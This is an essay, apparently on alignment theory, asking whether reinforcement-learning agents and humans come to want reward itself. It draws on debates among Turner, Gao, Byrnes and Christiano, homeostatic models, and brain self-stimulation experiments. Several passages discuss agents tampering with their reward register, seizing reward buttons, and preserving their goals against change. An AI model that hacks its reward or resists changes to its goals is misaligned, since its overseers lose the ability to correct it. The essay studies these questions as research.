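This is very close to the test in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The two tests would be the same if pleasure were the reward signal, but Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the prediction error and doubts that they are the same thing. His definition also requires the preference to be reliable, and pizza is an easy case because people eat it largely for the taste. A parent who could have either a thriving child or the pleasant but false belief that her child was thriving might well choose the thriving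 child.

Turner was guessing about the pizza, without survey data. If he is right, he can claim only that people usually want reward less than they want other things. He accepts this, and also that some people value reward strongly. He regards those people as the best remaining evidence that a learning agent can come to value reward for its own sake.

A moderate person might also want reward more than she appears to. One commenter on *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, the forum version of Turner's reassessment, expects that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. He suspects that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward. If he is right, someone who cared only about reward might still keep her job, see her friends and refuse cocaine, so her everyday behaviour would not show how strongly she wanted reward.

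### Is there any such thing as wanting reward?

Gao went further than Turner and argued that no policy could aim at reward if the learner is a physical part of the world it acts on.

Imagine a robot that earns reward for clearing up rubbish. It has a camera, a program that turns the picture into a number, a memory register that stores the number and a procedure that uses the number to change the robot's policy. The policy might aim for a clean floor, a camera picture of a clean floor, a program that always returns high numbers, a large number in the register or even a misfire in a particular transistor. Any of these aims could earn a lot of reward, and each is about a physical fact. Gao argues that there is no further thing called "reward" for a policy to aim for.

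This is partly a question of what "reward" means. Money can be a coin, a banknote or an entry in a bank's computer, and people can still want it. Similarly, someone who says she wants reward could mean that she wants whatever physical event acts as reward in her brain. Gao himself nearly accepted this in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, where he describes tampering directly with the signal as about as close as a physical agent can get to maximising reward.

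The argument has more substance when the physical events involved in reward can be separated. In a brain, "the reward signal" could mean the firing of dopamine neurons, the release of dopamine in the striatum or the resulting changes in the connections there. These normally occur together. Suppose a surgeon offered to stimulate the neurons while a drug blocked the dopamine receptors. Someone who wanted the firing would accept, but someone who wanted the changed connections would refuse. Earlier rewards could not have taught either person which event to want, because all three happened each time.

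So an agent can also wirehead without wanting reward as such. It may have an aim about the register that records its reward, which is an ordinary aim about the world, and a policy with that aim will tamper with the register if it can. Gao thinks a powerful enough learning algorithm could well settle on such a policy, because the policies that earn the most reward overall tamper with the register.

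Gao added that a policy could in principle care about the register even after someone disconnected it from the learning algorithm, but he did not expect training to select for this. Training can compare policies only while it is running, so a policy that tampers and then cuts the connection has earned as much reward up to that point as one that tampers and leaves it connected.

It is often more useful to ask which physical event a person is aiming at than whether she "wants reward". A commenter on Turner's reassessment recommends asking the same question about AI systems by mapping the chain of causes that leads to the reward signal. Another commenter treats obesity as a mild human version of reward optimisation, since sugary and fatty foods are far more rewarding than what people ate before the twentieth century. In Gao's terms, someone who eats these foods is gaming the specification. She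 wants a doughnut, for example, and has changed what she eats without altering her reward system.

### Would a reward-seeking policy win?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to Turner's conclusion in a comment on the essay. He argued that in a system that understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Training favours policies that earn more, so it should move the system towards the reward-seeking policy over time.

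Suppose a task-completing policy and a reward-seeking policy both earn 1 in 95 situations out of 100. In the other five, completing the task earns nothing and some other action earns 1, so the task-completing policy averages 0.95 and the reward-seeking policy averages 1. Christiano considers this difference a strong reason in itself to expect training to produce the reward-seeking policy. Turner replied that the difference doesn't explain, step by step, how training would do so.

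Turner's essay had already answered a simpler version of the objection. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The rewards alone give no reason to expect one of these aims over the others. Byrnes makes a similar observation in *The alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AI, but he adds a point that supports Christiano. Liking the reward signal is consistent with any possible history of rewards, while any other aim might fail to match the rewards at some point.

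Turner also pointed to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it. Christiano countered that people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger.

The main reply to Christiano is that an agent learns only from situations it encounters. Turner imagined an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, the blueberry has no effect on it. Byrnes added that if reward and task completion go together in an agent's early experience, the agent could come to want the task, the reward or both. An agent that mostly wants the task can keep that aim by staying away from situations where the two conflict, as Byrnes does by avoiding highly addictive drugs.

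Christiano answered that this works only if reward matches the task perfectly in the situations the agent does encounter, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another participant in the discussion explained that an agent can avoid one large gap between task and reward, such as a chance to seize control of the reward, but not small gaps that turn up everywhere. For example, an AI system that learns from human ratings can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the rater will like.

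Such gaps are common in human life. Suppose that candy brings a reward of 1 when a child is hungry and 0 when she is full, and that these occasions alternate. The value of candy settles at around 0.5. She then acquires the idea of the reward signal and can tell in advance whether it will come. Finders Keepers protects the first good predictor only until a better one appears, and this idea predicts the reward better than candy does, so the rule gradually shifts value from candy to the signal. After 20 more occasions of each kind, the signal has a value of 0.83 and candy has a value of 0.10.

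But the child can only foresee the signal by noticing something else, in this case her hunger. If she already has the idea of "candy when I'm hungry", that idea predicts the reward as well as the idea of the signal does, and it keeps the credit because it came first. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest where no idea about the world predicts reward as well as the idea of reward does. People have many ideas about the world, so such cases should be fairly rare, but no one has measured how much of human reward they account for.

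Turner acknowledges another advantage of the idea of reward. When an agent trains on many tasks, all of them can strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen a habit specific to mazes. People have a wider range of tasks than most agents do. Turner responds that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

Factors other than reward may also shape the policy. As Byrnes noted in the discussion, many training methods favour simpler policies, so training may settle on one that earns slightly less reward. Christiano compares two finished policies, whereas a brain adjusts a single policy gradually. A small correction might teach the task-completing policy exceptions for the five situations where it earns less reward, without changing its aim.

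Christiano also doubted that people are good evidence for Turner's view. He argued that human brains do much more than search for policies that earn reward, and he could not see how reward alone would produce the details of people's fear of death or their desire for their children to succeed. Byrnes agreed that reward is not the only influence on what people pursue, though he gives it an outsized role. The neuroscience supports Christiano, since the evidence that reward trains the striatum is much stronger than the evidence that it trains the rest of the brain. People may want some things other than reward because reward did not create those wants.

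### Does the argument cover a brain that plans?

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which change a policy directly in response to reward. People also plan, so the essay does not fully cover them.

In a footnote, Turner says he expects similar conclusions to hold for many planners. He makes an exception for AIXI, which would wirehead. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected total reward across all the futures it considers possible. Hibbard describes a related result by Ring and Orseau (2011), who showed that idealised RL agents given access to a "delusion box" that could raise their observed reward would choose to use it. Turner does not expect the same from a program that searches through possible moves and judges the resulting positions with a learned network. He suspects the outcome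 depends on how much of the agent's thinking consists of search at the moment of choice.

How the planner scores its plans seems at least as important. Suppose someone is choosing between dinner with friends and an electrode, and she has read that the electrode would give ten times as much reward. If she scores plans by the reward she believes will follow, dinner gets 1 and the electrode gets 10. If she scores them by her learned desires, she still knows the same facts, but dinner gets about 1 and the electrode gets 0 because she has never used one.

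Byrnes's planner scores plans by its learned desires, so his account covers a case that Turner's essay leaves out. But planning in this way doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* argued that a cleaning robot judging plans by its present values would never destroy the camera it uses to spot rubbish, because the rubbish would stay on the floor. Another replied that it depends on what those values are. If the robot already values tampering highly, planning will help it tamper.

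People also disagree about how far a capable planner's learned desires can drift from expected reward. A critic of the blueberry example argued that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the reward, and so would go and get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing program that plans with a learned model, would do so. He saw getting the blueberry as no different from any other newly discovered plan with a high reward, and argued that a program that avoided such plans could not learn at all. Others answered that a planner's learned values can misestimate reward. The critic accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it common.

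The distinction between the two kinds of learning also isn't sharp, because model-free training can produce a system that adapts to reward much as a planner would. Imagine two networks that have learned to choose the left of two levers because it gives a reward. One has no memory. The other receives a record of its past rewards and was trained on tasks where the rewarded lever sometimes changes. If all training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the first network keeps choosing left. The second might fail five times and then switch, without any change to its connections. Turner's restriction applies to the training method and doesn't determine what kind of agent it will produce.

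Whether people want a reward they have only heard about depends largely on whether hearing about it changes how much reward they expect. The rats that inferred the value of a tone had already eaten the food it led them to expect. Someone who has only read about the electrode has never experienced its reward. Unless she generalises from other pleasures, reading about it may change her beliefs about the device but do very little to make her want it.

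## Why do people who know about wireheading refuse it?

People who enjoy pleasure, and who believe an electrode would give them a great deal of it, still turn the idea down. Gao's explanation is that they foresee how it would change what they care about. A woman who cares about her friends and her work expects that the electrode would make her care about the electrode instead. She judges that future by what she cares about now, so she refuses it. Someone who has only read about an electrode may also feel no pull towards it, but that would explain only why she never looks for one, not why she would refuse it.

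One explanation is what alignment researchers call goal preservation: an agent avoids an event that would change its present desires, because the change would keep those desires from being satisfied. Rival explanations include the way the body limits its own rewards. Surveys also suggest that people refuse wireheading less firmly than Gao assumes.

### Leaving some things untried

Byrnes gives an everyday example of goal preservation in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", where exploration is the RL term for trying new actions and entering new situations. To avoid cigarettes for this reason, he has to understand himself well enough to predict how smoking would change him.

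In the discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes argued that any workable agent needs this kind of foresight. An agent that had to try everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head. An agent that can foresee and avoid that harm can also foresee and avoid the effects of taking cocaine.

People may refuse a change even if it isn't harmful in any ordinary sense. Byrnes imagines a man several years into a disarmament project that he hopes will prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He might well be happier afterwards, but he would stop working on disarmament, so he declines.

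His reward system doesn't override his decision, because it learns only from what has happened. A commenter on *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* compares this to training a program that can take one of two branches. The training procedure calculates how the branch that ran contributed to the result, but it gets no information about what the other branch would have done.

Gao replied that this assumes a weak learning algorithm. If the human reward circuitry could plan even a little, it might steer people towards addictive things before they realised that those things were addictive. The rats that inferred a cue's value may have had some ability of this kind, but they had already experienced the reward itself.

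### Raspberries and a blueberry

Turner's blueberry-in-a-maze example shows how goal preservation is supposed to work. The agent wants raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and knows the blueberry would give 100.

Suppose the agent is planning the next ten days. Each day it can pick one raspberry or fetch one blueberry, and a new blueberry grows every night. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first blueberry would raise the learned value of blueberries from 0 to 20, while the value of a raspberry is 1. From then on, the agent would go to the maze every day.

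| Plan | Score by present desires | Score by predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberries for ten days | 10 | 10 |
| One blueberry, then raspberries for nine days | 9 | 109 |
| Blueberries for ten days | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent that scores plans by its present desires gives a blueberry no value, so it stays out of the maze whether or not it foresees that its desires would change. If it overlooks the change, it expects to miss one raspberry by visiting. If it foresees the change, it expects to miss all ten, because it would not go back to raspberries after the first blueberry.

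Foresight affects the decision only when the maze also offers something the agent already wants. Suppose a bush at the entrance holds two raspberries that will not grow back. An agent that overlooks the change expects two raspberries on the first day and nine more afterwards. It goes, because 11 is more than the 10 it expects if it stays away. An agent that foresees the change expects only the two from the bush, so it stays away.

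An agent may refuse an electrode because it is indifferent to it or because it foresees the consequences. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an indifferent AI system, whose rewards have strengthened its thoughts about collecting trash. It correctly believes that pressing a certain button would trigger a reward and make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its history gives it a reason to want that. Most people have at least a weak wish to feel good, so the electrode has some appeal for them, like the bush by the maze, and they need foresight to refuse it.

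### Would a good planner go for the blueberry?

The critic who bet that EfficientZero would fetch the blueberry argued that predicting a large change in favour of blueberries already means predicting that they have high value.

Turner answered that people can predict such changes without knowing anything about reward. Long before anyone had heard of reward circuitry, people noticed that indulging a vice makes a person more likely to indulge it again. He said he didn't know how strong this effect would have to be before an agent acted to avoid it. He also expected an artificial agent to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value.

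The defence was that a planner's learned values can differ from the true rewards. The critic replied that programs such as EfficientZero also use their planning to correct those values.

The planner's choice depends on whether it scores its plans by present desires or by predicted reward, as in the choice between dinner and the electrode. Either kind of planner can know every number in the table, including the 1,000. More intelligence would make its predictions more accurate but wouldn't change which column it uses to score plans.

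Training could produce either kind of planner, as the two-lever example suggested and *when is reward ever the optimization target* also argues. Which kind people are is an empirical question, and their knowledge of neuroscience does not settle it.

Gao's explanation has a problem if people combine the two methods of scoring. Suppose a person gives predicted reward a weight of w and her present desires a weight of 1 − w. Picking raspberries scores 10 whatever w is, and the maze scores 1,000w, so she will go into the maze if w is more than 0.01. Byrnes believes that almost everyone has a weak wish for reward. If that wish grew in proportion to the reward, a strong enough electrode would tempt almost everyone, however well they foresaw the consequences. The explanation works for large rewards only if the wish for reward levels off, or if people don't really believe the reward would be so large.

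The critic's own explanation was that people avoid drugs because immediate pleasure is only one part of what they pursue. He thought their long-term planning aims more at empowerment, meaning the ability to influence what happens later. Someone who only presses a button has very little of that ability. Refusing for this reason also involves foresight, but it doesn't require wanting to keep one's present desires. A person who refused for this reason would object just as much to an accident that left her desires intact but took away her ability to act on them.

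How the agent learns also matters. One commenter noticed that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on goals that arise through training, seems to imply the reverse of Turner's conclusion. On that account, an agent that wants raspberries might fetch the blueberry so that it can keep wanting raspberries. Byrnes explained that this makes sense when training compares whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most reward, much as evolution does. Such training would replace an agent that earned less with one that had different goals. A brain, however, changes during a single life, so an agent with a brain would keep wanting raspberries by avoiding the blueberry.

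### Does refusing cocaine count against reinforcement learning?

In 2025 Byrnes debated the same issue with a reader who drew the opposite lesson from people's behaviour. Byrnes had imagined an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. A wire runs from the button to the agent's reward circuit. Byrnes expected the agent to want the button pressed, and perhaps to seize control of it, but not necessarily to break open the wall and short the wire.

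The reader thought this outcome was too delicate, because a very simple agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, a more intelligent one would insist on the real button, and an even more intelligent one would turn to the wire. Byrnes answered that he liked to think he was fairly smart, and he didn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

Both men accepted that sensible people avoid cocaine. The reader concluded that learning from reward can't fully explain human desires. He suggested that evolution did much of the learning and gave people a concern for the real world. Byrnes assumed that the brain does learn by RL, and concluded that such learning doesn't make a person want cocaine. Since both theories predict that sensible people will avoid cocaine, the fact that they do isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

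Byrnes's answer to the case of the video was that the agent keeps learning, so it loses interest when a video brings no reward. He compared this to a woman who has always liked jazz but becomes depressed, gets no pleasure from a record, and doesn't put it on again. Shorting the wire, by contrast, would bring reward, but until the agent has tried it, the agent judges the plan by its old values. By those values the plan is bad, because it would destroy the button the agent cares about and stop the agent caring about it.

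The reader's theory could in principle make a different prediction, that if evolution gave people a general concern for reality, they should resist false rewards even after trying them. But people often don't resist them. They enjoy saccharin even when they know it has no calories, and they cry at films. Any built-in concern for reality would have to be selective.

de Font Reaulx takes another approach in slides from 2026. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about some basic value, and that the mind treats this value as its target. An electrode would then be like a match held under a thermometer, which raises the reading without warming the room. A person who knew this would have a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with protecting her desires. But knowing that the evidence is false might not prevent the signal from changing her once the current was on.

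### Changes that people don't mind

People try to protect only some of their desires. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if this reversed some day, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children.

The difference seems to lie in what each desire is about. When Byrnes buys ice cream, he wants something he will enjoy, and he would be happy with strawberry if his tastes changed. His love for his children includes wanting them to do well in twenty years' time, and he is less likely to help them if he stops caring. He therefore expects agents to preserve their goals mainly when they have desires about the distant future. He regards this as a very strong default, though not an inevitable one. Some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them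 if they ever turn conservative, yet many adults look back on how their values have changed and feel that they have grown wiser. Byrnes notes that a cynic would reply that they had little choice and are rationalising.

If people refuse wireheading to preserve their goals, those with long projects or dependent children should be the most reluctant to accept an electrode, and those who care mainly about how they feel from day to day should be more willing.

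*What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* suggests an origin for this reluctance that requires less deliberate planning. Nothing in the brain's learning process preserves a value if another strategy earns far more reward, so the values that last will tend to be those that steer a person away from whatever would replace them. Since almost nobody has been offered a wireheading electrode, this avoidance would have to develop through smaller temptations and then extend to larger ones. This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture.

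### Rewards that run out

The blueberry example assumes that anyone can get a reward of 100 every day. But the rewards from eating and drinking shrink as the body's needs are met. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model in which reward comes from homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

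Each quantity h has an ideal value h*, its set point. The "drive" D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward r is the amount by which an outcome K lowers the drive:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the state of the whole body, the sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and n and m set the shape of the curve. With one quantity and n = 2m, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10, the animal's state is 6 and each meal adds 2.

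| Meal | State before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 → 8 | 16 → 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 → 10 | 4 → 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 → 12 | 0 → 4 | −4 |

The third meal is a punishment, even though it is identical to the others. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an animal at 6 can get a total reward of at most 16 by moving to its set point, whichever route it takes. Only an animal whose state has fallen to 0 can get a reward of 100.

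The animal can't gain reward overall by starving itself in order to enjoy eating again. Dropping from 10 to 8 brings a reward of −4, and returning to 10 brings 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return counts for only 3.6, so the animal loses 0.4. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that when an agent discounts future rewards, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points.

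Some physiological evidence supports such a system. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews findings that nerve signals about the body's state reach dopamine areas such as the VTA, and that dopamine responses change with that state as the model predicts. The paper also discusses proposals to extend the model to money and social contact. It is much less certain whether friendship has a set point in the same sense as blood sugar.

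Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, thinks loops of this kind are among the main mechanisms that stop the brain from wireheading itself, with "surprising but partial success". People quickly get used to good fortune, and a full stomach makes food less attractive, so no ordinary pleasure stays as rewarding as it was at first. This could also help with the problem of the weak wish for reward, because a person who has learned from experience that every pleasure fades may not expect the electrode to be 100 times as rewarding as dinner.

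### An electrode outside the loop

Experiments with food and water show that what an animal finds rewarding can differ from what its body needs. Keramati and Gutkin describe work from 1969 in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow key replaced it. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals soon switched to it. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water straight to the stomach, and these animals showed no interest in the key.

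Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain uses the taste and feel of food and water to estimate what they will do for the body, and calculates reward from this estimate. Water that bypasses the mouth relieves thirst without producing reward. However, the actual effect on the body may also contribute to reward, because in a 2022 study cited by Yoshida and colleagues, mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

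An electrode would produce reward without meeting any need. The nearest thing in the model is T, an amount that Keramati and Gutkin add to the reward for very sweet, salty or fatty food, whatever the animal's state. If T is 5, the three meals in the table bring rewards of 17, 9 and 1. A fourth would bring −7, so the animal overeats by one meal and then stops. The food still fills it up, and this eventually outweighs the extra reward.

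Pressing a button for electrical brain stimulation doesn't reduce an animal's hunger. Suppose that each press brings an extra reward of 10 and uses up 1 unit of energy, and that the animal always chooses the action with the larger immediate reward. It starts at its energy set point of 10. After subtracting the effect of growing hunger, the first three presses bring rewards of 9, 7 and 5. The animal's energy is now 7, and another press would bring 3 while a meal would bring 8, so it stops to eat. If each press brings an extra 100 instead, pressing remains more rewarding than eating until the animal's energy reaches 0. In this model, hunger therefore protects an animal from a weak electrode but not from a strong one. Experiments with real electrodes can test whether animals behave this way.

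The loop also doesn't make anyone refuse an electrode beforehand, because it operates only once a person is receiving the reward. Keramati and Gutkin show that an agent can avoid some disasters without foresight. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point, made a million one-unit moves, and never got more than 40 units from the set point. Every step in the wrong direction brought a punishment, so the agent turned back long before reaching a fatal state. But the first press of an electrode's button brings a reward, so the person gets no such warning.

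Millidge doubts that people would refuse. He thinks many would probably remove these loops if they could, to feel pleasure without building up tolerance. If he is right, biology holds most people back much more than foresight does.

He also notes that never having tried something doesn't always protect a person from wanting it. When Morrison and Berridge changed the brain signals that reflect an animal's bodily needs, the animal pursued something it had only ever found repulsive. To explain such rapid changes, Millidge proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need. A person's desires could therefore shift before she has any new experience of reward. Someone who refuses an electrode when she is well might judge it differently during months of severe pain, even if she has learned nothing new about it.

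### What people say about an experience machine

For decades, philosophers have asked people about a similar choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted by stimulating her brain. She would float in a tank, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

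Most people refuse when asked whether they would connect to Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014) reported in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* that 84 per cent of his participants would not connect.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along because of a mistake, and to choose between staying connected and leaving for their real lives. He told different students different things about what those lives were like.

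| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, most would have left in every case. About half stayed even when they would have left for a life of wealth and art. De Brigard attributed much of this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the situation one is already in. The same bias would lead people to turn down Nozick's original offer, since they are used to reality.

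Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Most of the stranger's best experiences had come from the machine. When participants were asked which life he should choose from then on, they split almost evenly. The large majority against Nozick's machine therefore seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

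However, goal preservation predicts some attachment to the status quo. A student who imagines having always lived in the machine also imagines that her friends and ambitions belong to that life. If she judges the offer to leave by the desires she would have there, she has good reason to stay, just as someone outside has good reason not to enter. The surveys can't distinguish goal preservation from a mere dislike of change. The prison case shows that the alternative also affects people's choices, which fits the idea that relief is worth most to people who are furthest from where they need to be.

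The experience machine is also an imperfect stand-in for an electrode. It gives a person false experiences, whereas wireheading in Gao's narrow sense tampers directly with the reward signal. Someone in the machine could still love her children and want to write novels, while wrongly believing that her children were with her. She might refuse the machine because she wants real children, even if she did not fear that her desires would change.

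### Other reasons to say no

Many people have never wireheaded because nobody has offered them the chance, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would refuse. Those who say they would refuse may be thinking of a surgeon drilling into their skull, or of what their families would say. Some may doubt that the device would work as described. People can have any of these reasons without foreseeing a change in their desires.

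One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask which changes to the offer would win a person over.

| Reason for refusing | Offer that should change her mind |
|---|---|
| Surgery is dangerous | A safe device that needs no surgery |
| Other people would disapprove | A device that nobody else would know about |
| She prefers what she is used to | A device that she has had since childhood |
| It would leave her unable to do anything else | A short session with a fixed end |
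| It would change what she wants | A session that leaves her desires as they were |

The last offer tests Gao's explanation most directly. A drug would prevent the brain from learning anything during the session, so the person would enjoy an hour of pleasure and leave with the same desires she had before. If goal preservation is her main reason for refusing, she should be much more willing to accept this than an ordinary session of the same length. If she still refuses, she has some other reason. The experience-machine surveys didn't include a choice like this.

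Patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons are in a better position to answer than survey participants, because they have already had the surgery and some have been able to control the current themselves.

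## What happens when reward is delivered directly to the brain?

In *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, Gao predicts that an electrode delivering reward directly would rewire the brain of anyone who accepted it, so that they would want to keep it. Very few people have controlled the current in such an electrode, so the best tests of this prediction come from rats and mice. Treatments for Parkinson's disease act on the brain's dopamine system, so they provide a less direct test in far more people.

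### Rats with a pedal

According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second shocks into the brain of a rat in an open field when he happened to notice that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. He and Peter Milner then put rats in a box where they could deliver the shocks themselves, and published the results in 1954.

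*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments in which rats could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or less. A rat with a working electrode in one of the best sites began searching the box after its first shock, and after two or three presses it settled down to one or two a second. As Gao would expect, the rat was not drawn to the pedal before the current came on.

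The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

In one early experiment, researchers placed 76 electrodes at roughly random points in the middle and front of rats' brains. The rats worked for stimulation at 36 points, avoided it at 11 and showed no preference at the other 29.

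Olds put the pedal at the far end of a maze to test whether fast pressing was a compulsion that existed only while the rat stood at the pedal. Hungry rats ran the maze for brain stimulation, and their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They had received no current since the day before, so they were running towards something they had learned to want. In another test, well-fed rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next few shocks to the brain. They put up with more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept to reach a meal.

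### Did the rats starve?

In the longest run that Olds described in detail, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate when it woke up. In the popular version of these experiments, which AISafety.info repeats, some of the rats instead pressed until they died of hunger or thirst.

Rats with electrodes further forward, in the septal area, seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had access to the stimulation for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times when it had access for 24 hours.

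The story that rats starve themselves for brain stimulation has a basis, but the result depends on the feeding schedule. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for food or brain stimulation. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, made food and stimulation available around the clock. Their rats pressed for weeks and still ate enough to maintain their weight.

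Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily needs allows for both outcomes, depending on how strong the stimulation is. The rat experiments show that the time available matters too. A rat that can press for stimulation all day loses very little by stopping for a meal, but a rat with only one hour for both pressing and eating has to give up some stimulation to eat.

### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

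An electric current excites every kind of cell near the wire, so these experiments can't show which cells produce the effect. Researchers can target only dopamine neurons with lasers like those in the blocking experiments, and they have let mice control the laser.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that untrained mice readily learned to press a lever to have these neurons stimulated with light, without any food or other natural reward. The mice did not slow down over time, as mice working for food do when they get full. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each burst of light, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, which suggests that they were trying to keep the stimulation at a certain rate rather than get as much as possible.

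The desire can also fade quickly. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice quickly learned to stimulate themselves, then rapidly cut back once the lever stopped working. The prediction-error rule can account for both this result and Olds's rats, which still wanted the stimulation the next morning. Suppose the lever has a learned value of 10 and the learning rate is 0.2, as it was for the commuter's roll. Each press without a result removes a fifth of the value, so it drops below 1 after 11 presses, or about 11 seconds at one press a second. A night away from the lever leaves the value unchanged, because the animal learns only when an outcome differs from what it expected.

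Stimulating the cells that receive dopamine has more mixed effects. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) compared neurons that carry D1 dopamine receptors with neurons that carry D2 receptors. Mice worked hard to activate the D1 neurons but were ambivalent about activating the D2 neurons. An electrode in the nucleus accumbens would excite both types.

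### Which mice keep going when it hurts

If the reward system rewires the whole animal, the animal should keep seeking the reward even when doing so has serious consequences. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva tested this in 2018 with mice that had learned to press a lever to switch on a laser aimed at their own dopamine neurons. The researchers then added a mild electric shock. According to *Drugs of abuse*, a summary from NCCR-Synapsy, the Swiss research centre involved in the work, 40 per cent of the mice soon stopped pressing and 60 per cent carried on.

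The connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that takes part in decisions, to the upper striatum was more active in the mice that persisted than in those that stopped. When the team reduced its activity in a persistent mouse, the mouse stopped pressing, and when they strengthened the connection in a mouse that had stopped, that mouse became compulsive. This change is the closest thing to literal rewiring in any of these experiments, and it involves a region well outside the dopamine system. But it did not happen in every animal, and the researchers could not explain why, since the mice were genetically identical and had all learned to press for the same stimulation.

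Mice that keep stimulating themselves despite shocks may do so because the shocks bother them less. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, paired every third burst of laser light with a half-second shock to the feet and sorted the mice into resistant and sensitive groups. Before any punishment, the two groups had been willing to work about equally hard for the laser. During punishment, neurons in the superior colliculus, which helps detect threats, responded more weakly to the shock in the resistant mice. Suppressing these neurons made sensitive mice more resistant, and activating them made resistant mice stimulate themselves less.

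Yang and colleagues grouped the mice using a method that looks for clusters in behaviour and can divide even a continuous range into two, so there may not be two distinct kinds of mouse. Still, the experiment shows that two animals can want the stimulation equally but differ in what they will put up with to get it, a distinction Gao's prediction doesn't make.

Direct stimulation may also be harder to give up than a drug. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports that only 8 of 35 mice kept taking cocaine when every third dose came with a shock of the same strength. The two procedures differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, however.

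### People who controlled the current

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two men who carried a small device with buttons that stimulated different parts of their brains. One had narcolepsy and used a button connected to his septal area to stay awake. He said it felt like building up to an orgasm. The other had epilepsy and most often pressed a button that stimulated part of his thalamus, although it was not the most pleasurable. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he found it frustrating to keep trying to reach it.

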